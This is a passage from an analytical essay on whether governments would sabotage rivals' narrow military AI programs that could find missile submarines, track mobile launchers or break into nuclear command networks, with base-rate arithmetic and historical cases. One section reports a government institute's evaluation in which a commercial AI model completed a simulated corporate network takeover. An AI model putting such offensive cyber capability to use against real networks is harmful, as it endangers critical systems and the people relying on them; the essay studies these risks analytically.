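The American decision is also an imperfect precedent for Program A. A Chinese bomb in 1964 did not endanger the American ability to retaliate, so the United States could accept it. Russia could reason about Program A in roughly the same way, but Britain could not. The American decision is better evidence that governments would tolerate Program C, as long as it stayed out of nuclear command networks.

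### Nuclear-armed rivals and activity that looks harmless

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) acknowledge that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but doubt that the United States or China would do so over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either state going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

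They allow for exceptions, since a government might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this is especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate. They also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

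Part of this reasoning doesn't carry over to narrow programs. Navies have been finding and hiding submarines for more than a century, so admirals would not dismiss submarine detection as science fiction, and a sonar program on a naval base does not look harmless. But states routinely tolerate rivals' research on torpedoes, radar and spy satellites, so a project can be openly military without giving anyone a generally accepted reason for war. The fear of nuclear retaliation also applies to narrow programs at least as strongly as it does to AGI.

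Rendall and colleagues' doubts are therefore convincing about missile strikes on most narrow programs, but less so about hidden sabotage. A government can hack a rival's project without deciding to go to war, and hacking requires and risks so little that even a modest chance of success may justify it. This is bad for stable deterrence, because quiet attacks could become common while the threat of a decisive one remained hard to believe.

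The Cuban missile crisis suggests how much evidence a government might need to justify a preventive attack. President Kennedy had aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, so he knew what the weapons were and where to find them, and he could show the evidence to other governments. Even then, he chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. Britain would probably have no comparable evidence about a rival's AI that was still being trained to find submarines.

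## AI threats to nuclear retaliatory forces as a trigger

A government can tolerate many of a rival's weapons as long as it can retaliate with its own. A program that threatens this ability is therefore the most likely to provoke a preventive attack. An AI system might undermine retaliation by finding missile submarines, tracking mobile launchers, or blocking the launch order.

### Why hiding matters more than it did

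A *counterforce* attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that new technology has made such attacks much more practical. Governments have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting missiles in reinforced silos), by hiding them, and by building more than an attacker could destroy. Better guidance has made hardening less effective. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article.

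According to Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, two warheads from land-based Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. At that rate, an attack on 200 silos would leave about eight intact. Planners used to avoid sending a third warhead because the earlier explosions could destroy it or knock it off course, but Press thinks greater accuracy has largely solved this problem. If warheads fail independently, a 96 percent chance with two warheads implies 80 percent with one and about 99 percent with three, which would leave one or two of the 200 silos intact.

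Little of this improvement came from AI, but it makes AI more important. A country that can no longer rely on its silos to survive an attack has to depend more on hiding its weapons, and AI might be good at finding them.

### Finding missile submarines

Seawater absorbs light and radar waves within a short distance, but sound can travel through it for hundreds of miles. Long and Green (2015) explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, until the growing pressure speeds it up again. Sound waves bend toward the depth where they travel slowest, so they stay near it and lose little strength.

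The United States exploited this in the Cold War with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed that gave attack submarines and patrol aircraft a submarine's rough position. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities, which made them easier to find. American submarines sometimes followed one for its entire patrol, and in 1970 alone they collided at least three times with boats they were following. By Lieber and Press's account, the United States was at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, although the physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long.

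Those Soviet boats were noisy, and modern ones are much quieter. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the range of passive sonar, which only listens, seems to be shrinking for all submarines despite better signal processing. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent boat. But the pulse also alerts the crew, and coatings on the hull absorb some of the sound.

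AI mostly helps with passive sonar. A trained model can pick out the faint, regular sounds of pumps and propellers from those of waves, whales and merchant ships. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, compared this with quantum sensors, satellites and new acoustic equipment, and found that only this improved detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because a navy can install and maintain new sensors more easily in its own waters, where they protect its submarines, than in a distant ocean, where they might find another country's.

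Navies are trying AI for submarine detection. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). A Chinese study describes a system with a reported detection rate of 95 percent, and DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) considers whether the claim is a bluff.

Even an accurate detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean to hide in. An area of 20 million square kilometers contains 200,000 squares ten kilometers on a side. Suppose four of these squares contain a submarine, and a detection system flags 95 percent of the occupied squares but also one empty square in a thousand. Each scan would produce about four real alarms and 200 false ones. Repeated scans would help, because most noise does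 not move like a submarine, but the US Navy could add decoys that imitate a submarine's movement.

The owner of Program A, the submarine-finder, would also need to keep something close to each boat. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of small uncrewed vessels could eventually do this. A serious obstacle is that a submerged drone cannot easily report what it has found. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says that basic physics limits how far and how fast such drones can travel and how much they can communicate. Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late. The United States also has fewer crewed submarines to do the hunting, with 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022,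 down from 96 in 1985.

The public evidence therefore suggests that a fully successful Program A is not close, but it is less clear how much confidence this deserves, because navies keep their best results secret. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, complains that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War cases, which show only how vulnerable submarines were then. In their exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press's article has no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. Secrecy also limits Sanchez and Stefanick, who could not have published a classified breakthrough if one had occurred.

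### How many submarines an attacker must find

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 0.9 chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all four is about 0.66 (0.9⁴). If the chance for each is 0.99, that rises to about 0.96. The rival would still have to sink the submarines, so these figures are upper limits on its chance of destroying all four.

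Assuming the searches are independent is reasonable when luck decides each one, for example when a storm hides one boat or a patrol aircraft breaks down near another. The assumption fails when one new method works on a whole class of similar boats. In the extreme case, the method has a 0.9 chance of finding them all and otherwise finds none.

| Submarines at sea | Chance of finding all: 0.9 each, independent | Chance of finding all: 0.99 each, independent | Chance of finding all: one method, 0.9 chance of working on every boat |
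|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the last column, sending more submarines to sea gives no protection. The attacker could also trust a shared breakthrough more easily. If one method finds either every boat or none, an attacker that has secretly followed one boat for months can expect to find the rest. With independent searches, finding one boat would leave its chance of finding the other three at 0.73.

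Press says that a series of improvements by an adversary can turn submarines from the safest part of a country's arsenal into the most vulnerable, and that the country may not notice. He adds that the Soviet Union often didn't know how its submarines compared with the American forces hunting them.

Even one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Britain said in 2010 that each of its submarines would carry up to 40 warheads on patrol. An attacker with a 0.96 chance of finding all four submarines would still face at least a 1 in 25 chance of retaliation. Optimists, as Press calls them, think this is enough to deter almost anyone. Pessimists reply that deterrence must work even against a desperate government in the middle of a war, which might prefer that risk to the alternative.

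The threatened government's beliefs matter more for the question of sabotage. According to Press, nearly every nuclear-armed state has rejected the optimistic view when planning its own forces. A government might therefore try to stop Program A long before it was good enough to tempt the government's rival into attacking.

Britain's position is worse than the four-boat calculation suggests, because it normally keeps only one of its four missile submarines on patrol. The others are in or near port, where Stefanick says navies must assume that satellites can detect them. On an ordinary day, then, the first row of the table applies to Britain. In a crisis it could try to send out a second boat, which would help if finding each boat were a matter of chance, but not if its rival had a method that worked against the whole class.

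### Tracking mobile launchers

A missile truck in the open is easier to see than a submarine. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and combine the echoes into an image, so they work at night and through clouds. Ordinary camera satellites show more detail but need daylight and clear skies. Aircraft and satellites can also pick up radio signals. Press mentions sensors on the ground that detect a passing vehicle by its noise or vibration. Tunnels, forests and sheds hide missile trucks from many of these sensors.

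AI could help Program B, the launcher-tracker, by going through far more images than human analysts can and by learning where launchers usually go. Press writes that the United States has approached such hunts by observing the enemy's routes and routines for years in peacetime, placing sensors where launchers or submarines have to pass, and practicing following them. A model trained on those observations could narrow the search before a crisis begins. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) treats this hunt as a leading example of how AI, drones and data analysis change warfare.

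More frequent images help a great deal, because the search area grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw the truck. Cutting the gap between images from half an hour to six minutes would shrink the circle in the earlier example from more than 1,200 square kilometers to about 50. B's owner would need many satellites or drones to keep the gap that short.

The historical evidence is mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. But the United States had invested heavily in intercepting signals from Soviet mobile missiles, and Long and Green think it had more success than most outside analysts realized. Lieber and Press modeled how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch, and concluded that the country's launchers were very exposed.

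Ludvik points to a footnote in which they say the result does not apply directly to Russia or China. China has about 80 times the area of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. The area to search differs by less than that, because launchers need roads and usually stay within reach of a base, but the difference is still large. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, doubted even the North Korean case in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017). He questioned whether anyone could combine so much data reliably and get it to the right people in time, and expected North Korea to develop countermeasures.

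A defender can also field more launchers on land than at sea, because a truck costs far less than a submarine. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would leave about ten. Even with a 99 percent chance against each, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). Missile defense could stop some of the surviving warheads. If each of the ten remaining launchers fired one warhead and the attacker's defenses stopped 80 percent, about two would arrive. Press expects better radars to make missile defense more useful for this purpose. So B would be most frightening to a country with few launchers whose rival also had good missile defenses, which describes North Korea much better than Russia.

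### Blocking the order to retaliate

A country's weapons can survive an attack and still be useless if the crews never receive the order to fire. Program C, the network-breaker, might corrupt the data from warning radars, shut down the transmitters that send the order, or damage the equipment crews use to verify it. Submarines are especially hard to reach because only very low frequency radio waves penetrate far into seawater, and sending them takes enormous antennas on land or long wires trailed from aircraft.

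C could search old military software for flaws and, once inside a network, act faster than human hackers. But its owner would first have to get into systems that are usually separate from the internet, perhaps by bribing a technician or tampering with a spare part. The attack would then have to work at a chosen moment, although nobody could fully rehearse it and a routine software update might remove the flaw beforehand. Nuclear missiles themselves are a poor target. Press explains that American ones generally don't rely on outside signals in flight, partly because the ability to receive signals would give hackers a way in.

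Delay would matter most for missiles in silos. If an attacker could block the launch order for half an hour, its own warheads would have time to reach the silos. A submarine can wait much longer. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, kept in a safe on board, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Cutting off communications would therefore delay British retaliation but might not prevent it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on the launch order if nuclear explosions had killed its leaders.

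Less public evidence exists about this threat than about the other two. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which disable missiles before anyone fires them, and the use of AI to support them. It traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and the Navy. The article shows that the American military wants this capability, but not that the capability could stop Russia or China from retaliating.

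C might do more damage by stealing information. A stolen patrol plan could reveal where a submarine will be next month, which no sonar can do, and maintenance records could show which boats cannot sail. The navy could limit the harm by letting commanders choose their own routes and keeping the plans on paper.

### What nuclear states have done instead

Nuclear-armed states have faced counterforce threats for decades, and their best-documented response has been to change their own forces. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built more missile launchers, put several warheads on each, and hardened its silos. Long and Green add that Soviet forces once needed hours to respond even in the best circumstances, but later could launch within minutes during a crisis.

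The Soviet navy also stopped sending many of its missile submarines into the open ocean. Once it had longer-range missiles, it could keep the boats in waters near home, known as bastions, and protect them with ships, aircraft and mines. Russia and China still operate this way, according to Stefanick, because American attack submarines could detect their boats more easily elsewhere. In 1986 the United States announced that it would attack Soviet missile submarines inside the bastions. The Soviet Union continued to guard the bastions and built quieter boats. To build them, it had help from milling machines that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold it illegally and from secrets that the American naval officer John Walker had been selling it since the late 1960s.

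Missile defense produced a similar response. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting such defenses. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as an answer. They were meant to get past American defenses and included a warhead that glides and maneuvers toward its target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

China has expanded its nuclear arsenal. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected it to double from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years, and cited an American government projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China has also built hundreds of new silos and, according to the Pentagon, is working toward the ability to launch when it detects incoming missiles. American missile defense and counterforce plausibly explain part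 of this buildup, but perhaps not all of it. Press thinks China began to want a more reliable ability to retaliate as it became more powerful and more active abroad.

Neither country has a well-documented history of sabotaging American programs to find submarines or intercept missiles. This is some evidence that a state threatened by A or B would prefer to rebuild its own forces, though successful sabotage might have stayed secret. The Soviet Union also had few good targets during the Cold War. American submarine hunting depended on seabed microphones, crews and aircraft spread across two oceans, and for years the Soviets didn't know how well it worked. A government that learned of an unfinished AI system at two or three naval sites would have an easier target and more time to act.

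Russia and China have also prepared to attack sensors directly. Both have tested missiles that destroy satellites, China in 2007 and Russia in 2021. A country that feared B could plan to use such weapons against B's satellites in a war and leave the program alone in peacetime. But it would then have to act during a crisis, when destroying satellites that watch nuclear forces might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

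Britain could copy only some of these responses. In 2021 it raised the limit on its stockpile to 260 warheads, partly because of what it called technological threats. More warheads would help against missile defense, but they would be lost if the submarine carrying them were sunk. To reduce this vulnerability, Britain would need more submarines or a different kind of launcher. Press suggests that a rich country with a limited defense budget use a mixture of missile trucks, aircraft in hardened shelters, and attack submarines with nuclear cruise missiles. Britain decided in 2025 to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, but the United States controls those bombs, so they do not give Britain a second deterrent of its own.

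Building a real second deterrent would take years. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that the first American Columbia-class missile submarine has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. They worry that AI could produce new threats faster than that. For example, they suggest that a state could cheaply run a huge number of AI attempts to find new ways to identify undersea vehicles. They recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but admit that this could start an arms race.

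Decoys and changes to patrols are much quicker. An underwater drone that plays recordings of a missile submarine might take only months to field, and a commander can change course the same day. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of the contests that AI could change, and they advise the American military to use AI for deception as well as for large numbers of weapons. This advice would make little sense if AI helped only the side that is searching. A navy could use AI to design decoys that fool the kind of model its rival is likely to have.

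Press is less hopeful that submarines can stay hidden. He acknowledges the argument that AI could help deception as much as detection, but expects detection to keep improving as models train on more recordings. He says even skeptics concede that navies will be less sure their submarines are safe. This dispute would be hard to settle with public evidence, because a navy that knew its decoys worked would not want to say so.

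Launch on warning would do little for Britain. Under this policy, a government fires its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It protects missiles in silos, because radars and satellites can detect incoming missiles perhaps half an hour before they land. But a torpedo attack on a submarine would give London no such warning, and a sunken submarine cannot fire. The policy is also dangerous, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Press thinks countries can keep a reliable deterrent without it if they have several kinds of weapons, some mobile and some hardened.

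Sabotaging A would therefore usually add little to what Russia and China can already do. Britain's quick responses might not work against a detector trained on decoys, and its reliable ones would take a decade or more. Britain would be most tempted to sabotage A during those years, and it could try while buying decoys and planning new forces. These other responses reduce the need for sabotage but don't rule it out. Some cost more money than sabotage, since a hacking operation is much cheaper than a submarine. Their main advantage is that they don't require attacking a nuclear-armed country.

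Past crises also give some reason to wait. Ludvik finds that strong nuclear powers have repeatedly considered disarming much weaker ones, but that no such crisis has ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this mostly to conventional deterrence, and partly to alliances, norms and geography. A British government that expected this pattern to continue might accept several years of greater vulnerability. But it would be relying on its rival's caution, which Britain built its submarines to avoid.

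### Acting on a false belief

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about a rival's program, so it can attack a program that doesn't work or fail to react to one that is a real danger. The Soviet Union had little reason to worry about its submarines while it did not know how closely the United States was following them. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from the first spy satellites showed in the early 1960s that this "missile gap" did not exist, but by then the United States had already accelerated its own missile programs.

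A photograph couldn't settle a dispute about A in the same way. A navy can send an attack submarine to check whether anyone is trailing its missile boat, but it can't easily check whether a new AI model has recognized the boat's sound in seabed recordings. A denial wouldn't help either, because A's owner would deny having a working system whether or not it had one.

Coincidences could persuade a government that a rival's AI can find its submarines. Suppose the British government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has such an AI. If the rival does, one of its ships should appear near the British submarine on 80 percent of patrols. If it doesn't, a ship should appear by chance on 10 percent. After one encounter, the British should raise their estimate to about 30 percent, and after encounters on two patrols in a row, to about 77 percent. Patrols without an encounter should lower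 the estimate, but frightened officials may pay more attention to the encounters. Two chance encounters could be enough to make sabotage look worthwhile even if the rival's AI has never found a submarine.

A rival might exaggerate how well its AI detects submarines. Claiming a 95 percent detection rate could make an enemy more cautious or force it to spend money on countermeasures. But it could also lead the enemy to sabotage a laboratory whose system works only in tests. And if the rival's own leaders believed the claim, they might attempt a disarming strike that left a submarine able to retaliate.

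Press expects the fear of a disarming strike to cause arms races, mistrust and forces on high alert, even when no strike comes. Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders worried that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered their intelligence services to watch for signs of one. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The United States was not planning an attack, but American intelligence officers then had to decide whether the Soviet Union was planning one. Historians disagree about how close this came to war.

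## Whether a narrow program can be identified in time

A government can sabotage a rival's program only if it learns of the program early enough to stop it. Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if rivals can see much of each other's work. They think rivals probably can now, because training a leading general model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A narrow program may need far fewer, so it seems harder to identify than a race to superintelligence.

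A rival has to find out that a program exists, what it is for and how well it works. Program A, which is meant to find submarines, would be much easier to hide than a superintelligence project, but its purpose would be clearer to anyone who found it. An outsider would struggle to judge how well either project worked.

### The signs each program would leave

Specialized models can need far less computing than general ones. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of its protein program, in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, a total that the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported about 10²⁴ operations for ESM3, a much larger protein model released in 2024. Among general models, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1, also from 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's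 Grok 4, from 2025. By these figures, Grok 4 took more than 150,000 times as much computing as AlphaFold 2 and more than 400 times as much as ESM3.

The difference in electricity is just as large. The 16 chips that could train A in the earlier example would draw about 20 kilowatts with their servers, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Nobody could pick that out from the ordinary consumption of a naval base. A data center that trains leading general models draws hundreds of megawatts, at least 10,000 times as much, and needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

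Program B, the launcher-tracker, would have to process new images all day, but even this might not take many chips. Suppose it searches a million square kilometers every six minutes, using images with pixels half a meter wide. That is about 4 × 10¹² pixels per search and 240 searches a day. If the model spends 100,000 operations on each pixel, as a small image-recognition model does, three H100 chips could keep up. A model a hundred times more demanding would need about 300, which would still fit in one room and be much easier to hide than the satellites.

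The table compares the signs that a rival could look for. The entries are judgments based on what each project would need.

| Sign | Superintelligence project | A: finds missile submarines | B: tracks missile launchers | C: breaks into networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips | Perhaps a few dozen chips | Dozens to hundreds of chips | Very large if built from nothing, small if adapted from an existing model |
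| Electricity | Hundreds of megawatts or more | Lost in a naval base's normal use | Lost in an imagery center's normal use | Part of a commercial data center's use |
| Buildings | Enormous new halls with their own power supply | Existing naval offices | Existing offices and satellite ground stations | Rented space in commercial data centers |
| Staff | Thousands, many with public careers | A small group already doing secret work | Imagery analysts already doing secret work | Security researchers, whom banks and software companies also hire |
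| Data collection | Text, code and images with no obvious military purpose | Long recordings at sea, survey ships | Repeated images of missile bases and nearby roads | Copies of foreign software and industrial equipment |
| Procurement | Huge orders for chips and power equipment | Underwater microphones, cable, drones | Satellites, missiles that can change target in flight | Information about software flaws, often bought secretly |
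| Field tests | None outside the data center | Trials against the navy's own submarines | Trials against the army's own trucks | Attacks on replica networks indoors |

The first four signs support the critics' case against sabotage, especially for A. The last three are less one-sided, because A and B need information about real submarines and trucks, and gathering it requires putting equipment where a rival may notice it. But a navy can explain most of that equipment in other ways. When the United States began installing its seabed microphones in the 1950s, it said publicly that their shore stations were for oceanographic research.

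A small staff gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit, but each of them probably knows more about the whole project. Britain could learn more about A from one well-placed engineer than from years of satellite photographs.

It is easier to find a superintelligence project than to tell what it will produce. Satellites can reveal its buildings long before a rival knows whether the project will lead to a better chatbot or a system that can design its own successor.

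### Telling military from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a theory of why states can agree to limit some weapons but not others. It rates 24 technologies, from artillery to satellites, on two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the technology looks, how its makers develop it, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it depends partly on how cheap it is to make more. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating, and if integration is also high, they will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

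Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is niche and has its own isolated sites, so a country can admit inspectors without showing them the rest of its armed forces. Navies use warships for almost everything, but guns and armor make them easy to recognize, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors would need to see a great deal, and governments could not safely show it to them.

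A technology can move in or out of the dead zone. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked for inspections, because the Soviet Union launched its satellites and tested its missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, they kept their missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from open pads, so the United States could tell them apart by satellite, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspectors. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe rate military drones as easy to recognize only until 2006, when the first American commercial license helped create a civilian industry that used similar machines.

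Program C, the network-breaker, is squarely in the dead zone. Companies hire experts to attack their networks and find weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing, and a criminal or a government could use the same tools. Vaynman and Volpe put the market for this testing at $1–2 billion in 2021. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyberweapons as early as 1996, but no international agreement has ever prohibited states from developing or possessing them.

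B belongs partly in the dead zone, because the satellites it needs could also monitor crops or make maps. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, since a craft that can retrieve a satellite can also wreck one, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. The missiles that B would guide are much easier to recognize as military.

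Vaynman and Volpe rate sensors only as part of a weapon system, so placing A in their classification takes some inference. The nearest technology they rate is air defense, which combines radar with missiles. They rate it as easy to distinguish and highly integrated, because armed forces connect it to nearly everything else and civilians also use radar. A probably belongs in the same group, since fishermen and oceanographers also use sonar but do not link it to torpedoes. When states have limited such technologies, they have usually monitored compliance from outside or restricted what inspectors may see.

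A is harder to manage than the theory implies. An observer can count air-defense launchers, but a software update could double A's accuracy without adding anything to count. Britain could know that A is military and still know very little about whether its submarines remain safe.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make most military technology harder to recognize. For example, a cargo ship with AI navigation could become a crewless warship, without the crew quarters that would reveal its purpose. They accept that AI developed for niche military uses may be an exception. They also suggest that running military AI on isolated networks could leave signs a rival could detect. A navy would probably isolate A anyway, to protect its recordings. That would help a rival recognize A's purpose, but only after the rival had found it.

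### When a commercial model can already do the work

The search for C assumes that a government would set up a project to build it. By 2026, many of C's tasks no longer required such a project, because AI companies had developed general models that were very good at hacking.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on hacking problems of the kind used in security competitions. The model solved 73 percent of the expert-level problems. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, from finding out what was on it to controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

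An early version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Chance may explain part of the difference, with only ten attempts each. But small improvements also add up over a long attack. If the steps are independent and equally hard, raising the success rate on each from about 96 to about 98 percent would double the chance of finishing from 30 to 60 percent. A foreign intelligence service could easily miss an improvement that small.

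The tests do not show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended military network. AISI's staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI's conclusion, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, was about "vulnerable networks". Program C would have to get in by itself and avoid defenders who were trying to stop it.

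The highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. In the 2025 version, a model would reach that level for cyber capability if it could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This closely matches the description of C, so a company could build C unintentionally by continuing to improve a general model.

A government could therefore acquire much of C by buying access to a model like Mythos Preview, ordering a domestic company to provide one, or stealing a copy. It would still need people to choose targets, replicas of the networks it planned to attack, and a way into the real ones. This might take a few dozen people in an ordinary office. A rival looking for a large secret project would not find one, because the only large project would be the company's publicly announced commercial one.

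The computing behind C may be the easiest of the three to see, but observers can learn almost nothing from it about what a rival government intends. Every company that trains a leading general model would look like a possible builder of C. A government that treated them all as threats would have to sabotage much of the AI industry, including products that its own banks might use to find flaws in their networks.

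### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detection method can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous programs are rare. Suppose an intelligence service is watching 100 foreign programs, two of which are dangerous, and its method flags 80 percent of dangerous programs and 10 percent of harmless ones. On average, it would flag about ten harmless programs and fewer than two dangerous ones.

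Suppose a method flags 80 percent of dangerous programs and 10 percent of harmless ones, and a government applies it to 100 programs, two of them dangerous. On average, it will flag 1.6 dangerous programs (0.8 × 2) and 9.8 harmless ones (0.1 × 98). About 14 percent of the flagged programs will be dangerous (1.6 ÷ 11.4), so if the government sabotaged every flagged program, about six out of seven attacks would hit a harmless one. The method would also have a 36 percent chance of missing at least one dangerous program (1 − 0.8²). It can therefore lead to both of the mistakes that Arnold described in AI Frontiers.

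Using the 14 percent as *p* in the earlier rule for deciding whether to attack would cut the value of covert sabotage in the British example from £100 billion to £28 billion.

Finding more of the dangerous programs would barely raise the share of flagged programs that are dangerous. If the method flagged both dangerous programs every time, that share would still be only 17 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 62 percent, even if detection did not improve. To do this, A would have to learn what ordinary sonar research looks like, so that analysts do not mistake it for a breakthrough.

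The service could also check every flagged program with a second method. If the second method is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 57 percent of the programs that both flag will be dangerous. But requiring both methods to flag a program means catching only 64 percent of the dangerous ones. The methods may also not be independent. For example, an intercepted message and a spy's report do not confirm each other if both repeat the same exaggerated claim by an admiral seeking a bigger budget.

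The reliability of a warning depends as much on how common dangerous programs are as on the quality of the method. If 20 of the 100 programs were dangerous, two-thirds of those the original method flagged would be dangerous. A government that already expects the worst of a rival will assume that dangerous programs are common, and will therefore find the same evidence much more convincing.

### Biopreparat and Iraq

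The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director, said Biopreparat eventually employed more than 30,000 people.

Western governments had some warning of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons program, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years by the time the West understood its scale in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

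Vaynman and Volpe suggest part of the reason. The United States had concluded that biological weapons had little military value and had already decided to give them up, so it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviets had reached a different conclusion. A navy could make the same mistake about A. If its own scientists had tried and failed to find submarines with AI, it might dismiss early evidence that a rival had succeeded.

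Iraq was the opposite case. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. One reason was a report that Iraq had mobile laboratories that could make biological agents. That report came mostly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims, but he had made up the laboratories. The number of reports made the evidence look much stronger than a single unreliable witness could justify.

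United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections. They found no stockpiles, although Iraq had not accounted for all the weapons it once had. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without waiting for the inspectors to finish, and the search afterward found no stockpiles either.

In 2002, U.S. intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because of an earlier error. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than most analysts had believed. Having underestimated Iraq once, analysts were slow to accept that there might be little left to find. A government that had missed a rival's narrow AI project might likewise be too quick to conclude that it had found another.

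Both cases involved physical materials. Biopreparat had fermenters and test chambers, and inspectors in Iraq could look for shells and chemical traces. A trained model with a billion weights fits on a memory stick, so a search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence that A did not exist.

### What a military system would reveal later

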